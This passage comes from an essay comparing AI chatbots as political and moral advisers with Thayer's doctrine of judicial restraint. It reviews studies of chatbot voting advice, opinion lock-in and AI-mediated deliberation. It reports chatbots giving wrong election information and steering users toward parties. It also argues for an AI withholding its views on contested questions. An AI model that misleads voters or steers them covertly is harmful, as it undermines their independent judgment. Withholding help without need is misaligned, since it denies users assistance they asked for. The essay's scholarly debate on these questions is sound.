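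Japan provides the clearest example of different advisers making the same mistake. In the week before the February 2026 election, researchers gave five AI models from three companies the profiles of 1,001 imaginary voters. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions, although Japan has other parties on the left. The researchers traced this to the sources that the models could read. A voter who checked one company's model against another's would probably have taken their agreement as confirmation, even though their advice was far from independent.

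Chatbots also get plain facts wrong. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. ChatGPT was wrong about one time in ten and Claude about one time in three. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

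The companies have made most chatbots less willing to recommend a party. Before the Spanish election of 29 November 2026, researchers asked six assistants 61 political questions in four languages, such as which party handled immigration best, for a total of 1,464 queries. According to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), 10.2% of the answers recommended a party outright. ChatGPT did so in 14.3% of its answers, down from more than 43% in January. Claude and Gemini did so in fewer than 1%, but Grok did in 40.6%, slightly more than before.

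ChatGPT named the Socialists far more often than any other party, while Grok named them and the conservative People's Party about equally often. People who followed ChatGPT's advice would therefore have made somewhat different mistakes from those who followed Grok's. In another 20% of its answers, ChatGPT guided people less directly by suggesting different parties for voters with different priorities.

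The change in ChatGPT shows one advantage of a shared source, that its owner can correct a mistake for everyone at once. A newspaper error that thousands of people have absorbed is much harder to undo. But this is what Thayer meant by correction from outside. A company made the change, and most users will never know about it.

Most of these tests also used invented voters or accounts with no history, whereas a chatbot may remember what a real user has told it. Just before the American midterms, researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users in five states send election questions from their own accounts, twice with the memory setting on and twice with it off. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. Turning memory on shifted answers towards the user's own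 party by an average of only a tenth of a standard deviation, though individual answers could differ much more. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with memory on.

Personalized answers of this kind make users less likely to share the same errors, because Democrats and Republicans get opposite slants, which partly cancel out when they vote. But like flattery, these answers do not correct the mistakes each user already makes.

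### Models that learn from opinions they helped to form

A shared mistake could become permanent if AI were trained on the words of people it had misled. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that an assisted-dying law would be dangerous. The company trains its next model partly on conversations like hers, and the new model is slightly more likely to call such laws dangerous. When she asks again, she takes its answer as independent support and grows more certain, although the answer partly reflects her own opinion. Her next conversation, in which she expresses that greater certainty, is then added to the training data.

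Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that a whole population could become trapped in this way. They use "lock-in" for a state in which some ideas or values dominate and persist while the alternatives shrink or disappear. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity using private observations and an AI that reports everyone's combined current beliefs. People treat the report as new evidence even though it already includes their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice.

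Whether the group ends up with the truth depends on three numbers. *N* is the number of people plus the AI. λ₁ (lambda one) is the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives to the AI's report. A weight of 1 means treating a belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. If one person becomes more confident, the AI picks up λ₁ of the increase and passes it on to *N* − 1 people, each of whom takes up λ₂ of what the AI passes on. The total that comes back is therefore

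(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

times the original increase. If this product is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, every round adds more confidence than the last, and early errors grow faster than new observations can correct them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then settles on a false belief with certainty.

Qiu and colleagues describe this condition as fairly weak. With 100 people and one AI, it is met whenever both weights are above 0.1. But the result depends on how the AI's weighting changes as users are added. If the AI gave the whole crowd only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 1 divided by the number of people. The product would then equal λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group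 gets larger.

They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with different opinions on topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people never talked to each other or saw new evidence, and one model played them all, so their agreement may reflect that model more than how a human public would behave.

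The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between ChatGPT and 167,062 people who reached it through another website. They measured the variety of ideas in these users' own messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. On their main measure, however, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. They also followed the most active 1% of users across the updates. All six analyses of these users pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

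An update changes many things at once, and people may have used the new version for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. They also had no proof that OpenAI had trained its models on these conversations, and had to assume that the conversations resembled ChatGPT use in general. A loss of variety in messages is a weaker finding than lock-in, since people may ask about fewer subjects and still disagree about all of them. Burtch complains that in research on AI and uniformity generally, it is easy to mistake similar language for similar ideas.

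One possible way to prevent lock-in is to give each person a different AI. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) studies a mathematical model of writers who repeatedly use AI, and identifies conditions under which personalised models can preserve variety in their language. But Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, because a single person and a single AI can also reinforce each other's errors. Even so, people who were each trapped in a different error would still disagree to some extent, so somebody might notice the errors of others.

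Other forces also work against lock-in. People check facts, and models can learn some things without relying on human opinion, such as mathematics from proofs that a computer verifies. No such check exists for an opinion about assisted dying, so the loop would be hardest to break on value questions. The public corrected *Gobitis* partly because newspapers, government lawyers and a dissenting judge had kept opinions that did not come from Frankfurter. If they had all taken their view of the flag salute from him, and he had taken their agreement as proof that he was right, the decision might have lasted much longer.

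An AI company could test for lock-in by randomly assigning users to models that had or had not learned from recent conversations and comparing the users' opinions over several years. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run a smaller experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

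## The case that courts and AI can strengthen public reasoning

Thayer believed that people learn to reason about justice by having to settle questions of justice themselves. Many American lawyers since then have believed that people learn it better from a good teacher, and that the Supreme Court can be one. Some researchers now hope AI can play a similar role, and have built chatbots that question people about their views, argue the opposite side, or help a divided group write a statement its members can accept. If such tools work, asking an AI about a value question could give people practice in judging.

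### The Supreme Court as a teacher

Eugene Rostow, a Yale law professor, argued in his 1952 article "The Democratic Character of Judicial Review" that courts contribute to the public discussion that shapes American policy when they discuss a problem and declare a broad principle. He described the justices as "teachers in a vital national seminar". Judges publish their reasons, which journalists, schoolteachers and politicians can use or attack. On this view, the Court in *Barnette* both protected the Jehovah's Witnesses and explained to everyone else why a state should not make people profess a belief.

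Alexander Bickel was more worried about judicial review. In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962) he took seriously Thayer's warning that judicial review weakens democracy over time. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, quotes him calling it "a deviant institution in the American democracy". But Bickel thought that judges, who have time to reflect and no election to win, could remind people of principles they forget under pressure. Since judges could succeed only by persuading the public, he wanted them to move slowly. They could decline a case, or strike down a law on a narrow ground that left the legislature free to reconsider. In a later book he described the Court's important decisions as the beginnings of conversations with the people and their representatives. The Canadian ruling on assisted dying, which gave Parliament a year to write a new law, was close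 to what he had in mind.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in "The Forum of Principle" (1981) that judicial review makes a country debate its deepest moral questions as matters of principle and not only of political power. A court has to answer a family's argument even when the family has no allies and a school board could ignore it. In *Freedom's Law* (1996) he added that an important ruling often sets off a long national debate in newspapers, classrooms and homes, and that this debate focuses more on principle than ordinary lawmaking does.

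Rostow, Bickel and Dworkin disagreed with Thayer's assumption that a court ruling replaces public argument. They thought a ruling gives people something to argue about, and the half-century of argument over *Roe* supports their view.

### How much the public learns from rulings

A court can teach the public only if people hear what it decided. In June 2012, after months of heavy news coverage, the Supreme Court upheld most of President Obama's health care law. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans within days and found that only 55% knew this. The rest did not know what the Court had done or thought it had rejected most of the law. Far fewer than 55% can have followed the Court's reasons. People can also learn something the Court never said, like the sheriff who thought it had declared Jehovah's Witnesses traitors.

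In *Republican Schoolmaster* (1989), the political scientists Charles Franklin and Liane Kosaki examined how *Roe* affected public opinion on abortion. Support for abortion to protect a woman's health rose after the decision, but the public became more divided over abortion for other reasons, such as not wanting another child. Franklin and Kosaki thought that people had learned how to interpret the ruling from those around them, so it moved opinion in different directions in different groups.

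This is a problem for Rostow if he expected the justices to persuade the country. It is less of a problem for Bickel, since people can take part in a conversation and end up disagreeing more. But both studies measured what people knew or believed, so they don't show whether a more divided public was reasoning better or worse than before.

### Abortion in Parliament and in court

Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks courts are poor places to discuss principle. His main example of a better discussion is a 1966 House of Commons debate on a bill to liberalise abortion law. The debate fills about a hundred pages of the official record. The parties let their members vote as they liked, and Labour and Conservative members spoke on both sides. They discussed the moral status of the fetus, the situation of pregnant women and how far the law should govern private moral choices. Norman St John-Stevas,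 a Catholic who voted against the bill, praised the quality of the debate.

Waldron doubts that any opponent of abortion has ever praised *Roe* in that way. The Supreme Court's opinion is about fifty pages long, but only a couple of paragraphs deal with the moral importance of a woman's choice. A few more concern the fetus, mostly reporting that people disagree about it.

Waldron thinks the judges had an understandable reason for this. They have to show that they are entitled to decide, so they write about precedents and the wording of an old document. Thayer complained that legality was driving questions of justice out of legislatures, and Waldron finds that it drives them out of the judges' own opinions too. Elena Kagan, who later joined the Supreme Court, was among those who suggested to him that legal argument is less out of place if the aim is to protect legal rights rather than moral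 ones. He replied that a society still needs to consider the human interests and liberties in dispute, and that legal argument may or may not be a good way to do it.

One excellent debate and one thin opinion cannot show which institution usually reasons better. Waldron admits that legislatures sometimes act in panic or repeat slogans, and Tennessee's 2019 abortion ban was careless lawmaking. His case against judicial review also assumes a country where democratic institutions work and most citizens take rights seriously. And he compares judges with legislators, whereas Dworkin's 1996 claim was about the public, who could have a good argument at home about a badly reasoned opinion.

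Waldron's criticism of courts does not apply to AI, since a chatbot can discuss the moral question directly. If courts teach poorly because they talk about law and few people listen, a chatbot might do better by discussing morality with more people.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to improve public argument with AI is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, named the system after Jürgen Habermas because he thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

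The machine works with small groups, usually of five people. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The program uses these predictions to run a simulated election, and members then rank the leading statements themselves. They write private criticisms of the winner, the machine revises it in response, and members choose between the old and new versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

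The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, most of them recruited through an online research platform. In one experiment, with 75 groups of six, one member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and this experiment left out the stage of criticism and revision.

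Group members also moved closer to agreement. In the first of three main samples, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% before the discussions to 38.6% afterwards. Agreement did not increase when another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI in particular.

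Tessler and colleagues used a computer analysis of meaning to check whether a machine designed to find agreement simply favors the majority. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. Even so, members' opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Two hundred people chosen to match the British population used the machine in three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

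These experiments measured agreement and the quality of the machine's statements, not whether participants gave better reasons themselves or could later find common ground without the machine. Thayer would have noticed that the machine did one of the hardest parts of politics for them, finding words that opponents can accept. Participants wrote only to the machine and did not talk to one another. But they did have to criticise its drafts, and in a separate test with 245 people, groups ranked statements that took account of their criticisms above statements from a version of the machine that was not given them.

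Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a scholar, Volpe, who objects that Habermas never wanted deliberation designed to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a group statement as a fair account of where they still differ. Reluctance to take part is also a practical obstacle. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

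### Later trials of AI mediators

An AI can also join a live discussion. For *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew facts that the others did not, and the group had to combine them to identify the best candidate. In some groups, an AI that had not been told which candidate was best summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. The best candidate was the unanimous choice in 56.5% of the groups with the AI, compared with 32.6% of the groups without it.

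This trial measured correct decisions on a factual question while the AI was present. It is somewhat relevant to value questions, because people who argue about assisted dying also know different things. A nurse may have seen how patients change their minds, and a disabled man may know how doctors talk to him. An AI that drew out such knowledge would add to the argument without taking a side.

It is hard for an AI facilitator to take no side, however. In Parisi, Thain and colleagues' *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations among charities. The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, the study's main measure. Groups tended to agree closely without help, so there was little room to improve. But the facilitators did affect where the money went. Under one of them, the average share for the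 Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in discussions without AI. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators gave participants' proposals, including unusual ones, extra weight by repeatedly restating them.

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, but the facilitators did not make people's shares of the conversation more equal. Someone choosing a mediator based on users' preferences would therefore have learned little about whether it improved or steered the discussion.

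### Tools that question people or argue with them

Other tools prepare people individually before a group discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that gave no opinion but asked what they thought, which of their beliefs they knew to be true and which they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The discussions involved no AI.

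About 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot had a better discussion than the typical group that had watched the video. Answering the questions alone did not detectably improve the discussions, and it made people's opinions slightly more extreme. The chatbot helped mainly in groups whose members disagreed.

This trial measured the quality of reasons on a scale that gives credit for justifying a position, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. The AI model that scored the reasons had also questioned the participants, so its scores may have been biased towards the kind of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and with human checks of 108 messages, and found them reliable.

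Of these trials, Li's comes closest to testing whether people keep an ability after they stop using the tool, because participants argued without the chatbot, though only minutes after using it. Li and colleagues also stress that they designed their chatbot to be neutral and to ask questions, whereas companies design ordinary chatbots to answer them.

An AI can also take part in the argument itself:

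- In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussed moral questions with an AI teammate. A supportive one increased the share of claims that people backed with reasons or qualified. A contrarian one did not, but it widened the range of moral considerations they raised. This experiment measured the quality of reasons while the AI was there.
- In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people debated political issues with an AI. Some defended their own view while the AI argued against it, and others had to defend the opposite view. Those who defended their own view showed a larger immediate fall in hostility towards opponents and in the extremity of their opinions. The experiment measured attitudes, and its results also depended on how long afterwards the researchers looked.

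In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise tools that count a move towards the middle of a scale as success. A person who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, grown tired or deferred to the machine, and the score would be the same in each case. They also doubt that people should always meet in the middle on questions such as abortion, where each side may start from a coherent set of values.

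Hohnen-Ford and colleagues present a prototype, CONSIDER, that argues against the user's view to help the user work out what he or she values. They draw on Mill's argument in *On Liberty* that an opponent may be right or partly right, and that even one who is wholly wrong forces people to understand their own position instead of holding it out of habit. Talking privately with an AI also lets people discuss abortion without the social risks of discussing it with a neighbour. CONSIDER would succeed if users understood both views better, even if nobody changed sides. The paper describes its design and risks, but a trial is still needed to show whether it works.

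A tool's conversational style is not enough to show that it helps people think. Teng and colleagues used a chatbot to change people's moral ratings, and it had instructions to sound neutral, avoid taking sides and end each round with a question. A user could easily have mistaken it for the kind of chatbot that Li and colleagues built.

### The proposal to use AI for deliberation at scale

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study and discuss a public question, typically have 50 to 200 members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, that AI should bring this kind of discussion to far more people. AI could ask participants questions that make them reflect, summarise thousands of contributions, and moderate conversations that would otherwise need paid staff. The participants would still do the reasoning and reach the conclusions.

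They prefer AI that finds agreement in what people have already said over AI that writes statements for people to agree with, because the second kind may take over the work of deliberating. The Habermas Machine is the second, riskier kind. In an earlier experiment, Enríquez had people explain their views to a chatbot that asked questions and added no information. Their views became less extreme. Their arguments did not improve, so the change apparently came from understanding other perspectives better.

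Enríquez and colleagues also warn about over-reliance on AI, in terms close to Thayer's. They think citizens who let AI form their opinions may become less able to reason independently, and that agreement produced by AI without human deliberation would lack the "civic learning that makes agreement valuable". Their safeguards include making AI help optional, offering several options instead of one recommendation, and deliberately making it harder to accept an AI's conclusion. They claim only that parts of the proposal have worked in carefully designed settings.

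Lazar and Manuali (2024) are more doubtful in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They ask whether each of four uses of language models serves the purposes of democracy, which include treating citizens as equals, giving losers a reason to accept defeat, and letting people change their minds by meeting opponents.

They see promise in using AI to summarise public comments, but a summary may leave out the one brilliant suggestion or the few people a policy would badly hurt. They worry more about using AI to write consensus statements. People may approve of a statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement, and those who dislike it cannot inspect how the AI arrived at it, whereas anyone can understand how a majority vote works.

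*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up to the Habermas Machine experiments, offers a partial answer. The simulated election follows a known rule, which designers can change, for example to give minorities more weight. But a model predicts the votes, and its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English.

Lazar and Manuali object most to AI that stands in for citizens by predicting their views. They argue that people who hand politics over to a machine don't develop civic virtue and don't meet the opponents who might change their minds. They also doubt that AI representatives would be as varied as the people they represent. A comparison in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) supports that doubt. AI deliberators scored almost as well as humans for the quality of their discussion, but their views were less varied to begin with. On a measure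 of how far apart participants' views were before deliberating, the humans averaged 18.8 and the AIs about 6.5.

Lazar and Manuali consider facilitating discussions the most harmless of the four jobs, but not very useful. They think deliberation lacks people willing to give up their time, not people to run the meetings. They add that participants in the experiments discussed questions that mostly did not affect them, under conditions in which almost any method would look good. *Habermolt* (2026) starts from the same shortage of time but draws the opposite conclusion. Because AI mediators still require people to read, write and come back, it proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That would solve the attendance problem, but people would no longer do the deliberating that Thayer thought educated them.

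Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them in what they call the informal public sphere, where citizens find information, talk and hold leaders to account. There, an AI could help someone who struggles with the national language follow a debate. It could also choose less inflammatory posts for a social media feed.

### Ending an argument or supplying material for it

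A court or an AI adviser can strengthen public reasoning if people use what it says in further argument, and weaken it if they treat what it says as settling the question. Rostow and Dworkin expected court rulings to inform public debate, while Thayer expected people to let the rulings end it.

An adviser can strengthen or weaken public reasoning whether or not its word is binding. *Roe* was binding, but people kept arguing about abortion, while people in Landes's experiments moved, on average, towards a chatbot's recommendation even when it came with no reasons. Giving reasons helps only if somebody examines them, and most people never read a judicial opinion.

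What people do after using an AI matters more than what it tells them. In Li's experiment the chatbot gave no verdict, and everyone who used it then had to discuss the policy with two other people, usually including an opponent. The Habermas Machine gave groups a draft and asked them what was wrong with it. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about assisted dying has no such next step. After reading the same answer, she might take its best arguments to a public meeting and hear a nurse dispute them, or she might mark her ballot and think no more about it.

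Even when people use an adviser well, they may be no more capable without it. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish maths trial neither harmed nor improved students' performance once they worked alone. The mediation trials described here suggest that AI can improve a discussion on the day, but none tested people's reasoning weeks or months after they had stopped using it, so they don't show whether AI teaches people to reason better.

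## What restraint by an AI would require

Thayer wanted judges to hold back because he thought a court weakened people's sense of moral responsibility whenever it settled a question for them, even if it got the answer right. An AI company that shared his worry would have to train its chatbot to hold back too, at least on some questions. His clear-mistake rule, under which a court strikes down a law only if the law is unconstitutional beyond rational question, is a starting point for working out which ones.

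### The clear-mistake rule for a chatbot

An AI following the rule would give a firm verdict on a value question only when no informed and reasonable person could reach the opposite answer. On other value questions, it would give the relevant facts and the strongest arguments on each side. It would also tell the user where people are deciding the matter, such as a committee hearing or a coming referendum.

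An AI might have to withhold its conclusion even when it had excellent grounds for favouring one side, just as Thayer's judge might have to uphold a law he felt sure was unconstitutional. Its confidence would therefore not settle whether it could speak. A rule that let it speak whenever it was 90% confident would allow more and more verdicts as models improved, which is when Thayer would expect people to rely on AI most.

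Judges who defer leave a legislature's decision standing. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have not decided anything yet, so the AI has no decision to defer to. Thayer's rule fits better when users make up their minds first and then ask the AI to check their thinking. Suppose a voter writes that she opposes an assisted-dying bill because it would let doctors end the lives of people whose only illness is depression. If the bill covers only the terminally ill, she has made a clear mistake and the AI should correct it. If she objects instead that the state should never help anyone die, the AI should leave her conclusion alone.

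### Slavery, assisted dying and a parent's care

An AI asked whether slavery was wrong should plainly say yes and give reasons. Thayer thought a court's correction did some harm even when it was unavoidable, but here the harm would be slight, because hardly anyone is still making up their mind about slavery. The reasons matter because someone who can only repeat the answer might not recognise the same wrong in an unfamiliar form.

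The AI could not extend that verdict very far, because reasonable people disagree about whether governments owe reparations to the descendants of enslaved people and whether prisons may make inmates work. In 2024, Californians rejected a proposal to ban forced labour in prisons. A user who asks whether "prison slavery" is wrong has already assumed that prison labour is slavery, and the AI would have to separate that assumption from the question before replying.

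People who know all the facts still disagree about assisted dying, so the AI should not recommend voting for or against it. But it can be firm about the facts. A nurse who wants to know whether the safeguards are adequate can learn who would qualify, how many doctors would have to agree, and what happened under similar laws elsewhere. If she thinks Oregon's law allows assisted dying for depression alone, the AI should tell her that the law requires a terminal illness.

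A legal objection to Thayer suggests that the AI should do more than report that people disagree. Law & Liberty's *Why Thayer is Clearly Mistaken about Judicial Restraint* argues that he treated every unclear passage in the Constitution as leaving lawmakers a free choice, whereas judges in the early republic believed that legal methods could usually uncover the meaning. In its account, those judges required a clear violation to check their own passions, not because they thought the law gave no answer. Evidence can similarly narrow the hard question of whether assisted dying laws lead disabled patients to feel pressure to die. An AI that treated this question as a matter of taste would be using Thayer's rule as an excuse not to examine the evidence.

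The rule is less helpful if the nurse says that she values personal freedom above everything and asks which vote fits. Telling her would amount to a recommendation, although online voting questionnaires match people's opinions to parties in much the same way. The AI could answer and also mention the consideration most likely to make someone with her values hesitate, but it is unclear from Thayer's rule whether that would count as restraint.

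Thayer's kind of restraint works worst for a man who asks whether to move his mother into a care home. Reasonable people in his position choose differently, so the AI should give no verdict. But no legislature or electorate is working on the question, so the AI can only send him back to talk to his mother. It can still be firm in clear cases. If she has advanced dementia and keeps leaving the gas on, it can tell him that he can't go on leaving her alone all day. If her mind is sound and she refuses to go, it can tell him that he shouldn't trick her into it. Most families are somewhere in between, and a man who has not slept properly for months may need a friend's honest opinion more than a list of considerations. Thayer's reason for restraint was also political. He warned that a people that stops judging its laws loses the ability to govern itself, whereas a son who takes advice about his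 mother does not obviously harm anyone else.

Questions like his are far more common than questions about voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. That is at most 25 conversations, so the estimate is rough. People more often asked for information that could help them decide for themselves, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. In Anthropic's earlier study, people sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations. The two samples differ, but a company that applied the clear-mistake rule to everything would mostly withhold advice about jobs, illnesses and relatives.

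### What the companies tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. The current version, issued on 29 October 2026, now organises them around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", which is similar to what Thayer wanted for voters.

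The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that comes closest to a rule of restraint. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that decides for itself what people truly want, or how society should develop, because it would be substituting its judgment for theirs. OpenAI's example is an angry email. The model may mention that the user could regret sending it, but should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Likewise, if the man with the ageing mother has decided to move her into a care home, the model could ask how she feels about it and then help him find one.

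OpenAI also wants its models not to moralise unless asked. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan without insisting that the user first justify the business ethically. Objectivity is a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction. Voters, by contrast, could not release a judge from Thayer's clear-mistake rule by asking for a ruling.

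The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude resembles Thayer's rule more closely. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, and asks it by default not to volunteer opinions on hot-button political issues. This reticence mainly covers questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic adds that reticence does not excuse false balance, so Claude should say plainly that slavery is wrong. Claude should also be able to argue for a view it does not hold in terms that the view's supporters would accept.

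Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's rules as principles of action and Anthropic's as centred on character and virtue. Both kinds of rules are easiest to apply when the right answer is obvious without them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about hard cases. Thayer's clear-mistake rule has the same problem when slavery is the only example.

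Anthropic disagrees with Thayer about dependence. It accepts that people may rely on an AI as they rely on a good doctor or encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. In the AdviceAI experiment, a chatbot that had just recommended interpretive dance influenced people about as much as a useful one, so their trust did not respond to reliability. Even if it had done so perfectly, Thayer would have objected that they were still leaving the judging to someone else.

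### Designs meant to reduce deference

A company could also change how its chatbot gives advice, without deciding which questions are open. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish advisers that act as authorities from advisers that inspire. For example, if Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to trust him, but if he points at the window, she can see the rain for herself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want AI moral advisers to help users see moral reasons for themselves, preferably by questioning them as Socrates did, so that users come to care about those reasons and can still act well when the adviser is unavailable.

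Inspiration can work even when the adviser is wrong. In another of the paper's examples, Rahij greets Sonja with a running joke that she has botched the statistics in her latest article. She thinks it over and finds that she has. A chatbot's mistaken argument could help a voter in the same way if she examined it. But people can learn through inspiration only what they have the patience and ability to work out, whereas they can take almost anything on authority. The paper is a philosophical argument and does not test whether people would treat a chatbot that asks questions as just another authority.

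Some experiments have tested parts of the idea. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether the reasons given for claims on divisive subjects supported those claims. People spotted bad logic better when an AI turned its analysis into a question than when it explained the answer, even though its explanations were always correct. This is good evidence for asking questions, though only on a task that has right answers.

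In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested whether delaying an AI's suggestions makes people rely on them less. They asked 199 people to choose lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its suggestion at once with an explanation. Others had to choose first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it, and they followed fewer of the wrong suggestions. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. A delayed verdict might therefore do least for people who don't enjoy it, who are the users Thayer would have worried about.

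Showing people several views may not be enough to make them weigh those views fairly. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies of the death penalty, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. Both supporters and opponents found fault with the study they disliked and reported becoming more convinced of what they already thought. In a later experiment, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that it helped to ask students to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had gone the other way. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. An AI that set out both sides of the debate over assisted dying might therefore need to add a question of this kind.

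### Objections to restraint

Someone has to decide which questions are open to rational question. Justice Gray raised this difficulty with Thayer in 1884 and got no satisfactory answer, and the level of public agreement can't settle it. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. An AI that took near-unanimity as proof would have concluded in 1958 that such marriages were wrong and in 2021, with equal confidence, that they were right.

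The test therefore has to concern the quality of the reasons, and whoever applies it will sometimes get it wrong. A defender of the rule can reply that an AI with no rule also has to draw a line every time it answers, and people can't see where. The rule at least errs predictably, by leaving people to argue the question themselves. That is the right way to err on assisted dying, but the Supreme Court's restraint harmed the Jehovah's Witnesses until the Court overruled itself in 1943.

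Silence also influences people. West Virginia's school board read Frankfurter's refusal to strike down the flag salute as approval of it, and a user who gets a balanced answer may conclude that both sides are equally good. The AI must also choose which arguments to include in a balanced answer and which to put first. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a company can't avoid influencing people by training an AI to have no effect on beliefs, because such an AI would lie to stop people from changing their minds.

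Stray proposes a test that he calls maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side of a controversy should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. An answer about assisted dying would fail if 85% of supporters of the practice approved of the answer but only 45% of opponents did. A version that 70% of each side approved of would pass, and would be better than one that 50% of each side approved of. Outsiders can measure these approval rates, but someone must first decide whether the question is controversial and which sides count. In 1850, the test would also have required an answer about slavery that slaveholders found fair.

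Withholding an opinion to improve the asker's character can also be paternalistic, though OpenAI uses the term for a model that puts its judgment in place of the user's. An adult who wants to know what a well-read adviser thinks about assisted dying may reasonably resent getting a lesson in citizenship instead.

Making restraint a default that users can switch off would answer most of this complaint. It would also make restraint less effective, since the people most inclined to defer to the AI would presumably switch it off first. There is a better case for a firm rule on public questions, because a voter who copies an AI's answer affects others. In the earlier example, about 91 followers of a mistaken adviser were enough to give a vote of 1,001 people an even chance of going wrong. No comparable argument applies to the man and his mother. A sensible rule would therefore be strict about elections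 and laws and relaxed about private life, where the AI could offer a tentative opinion after asking what the user and the people affected think.

### Why self-restraint failed in the courts

Thayer left it to judges to apply his rule to themselves. Moyn and Stern consider this his great mistake. They argue that he suspected the problem was judges' institutional power to overrule a legislature, but offered a doctrine that judges were free to follow or ignore. He had taken the doctrine from the review of jury verdicts, which it suited better than a contest for power between a court and a democracy.

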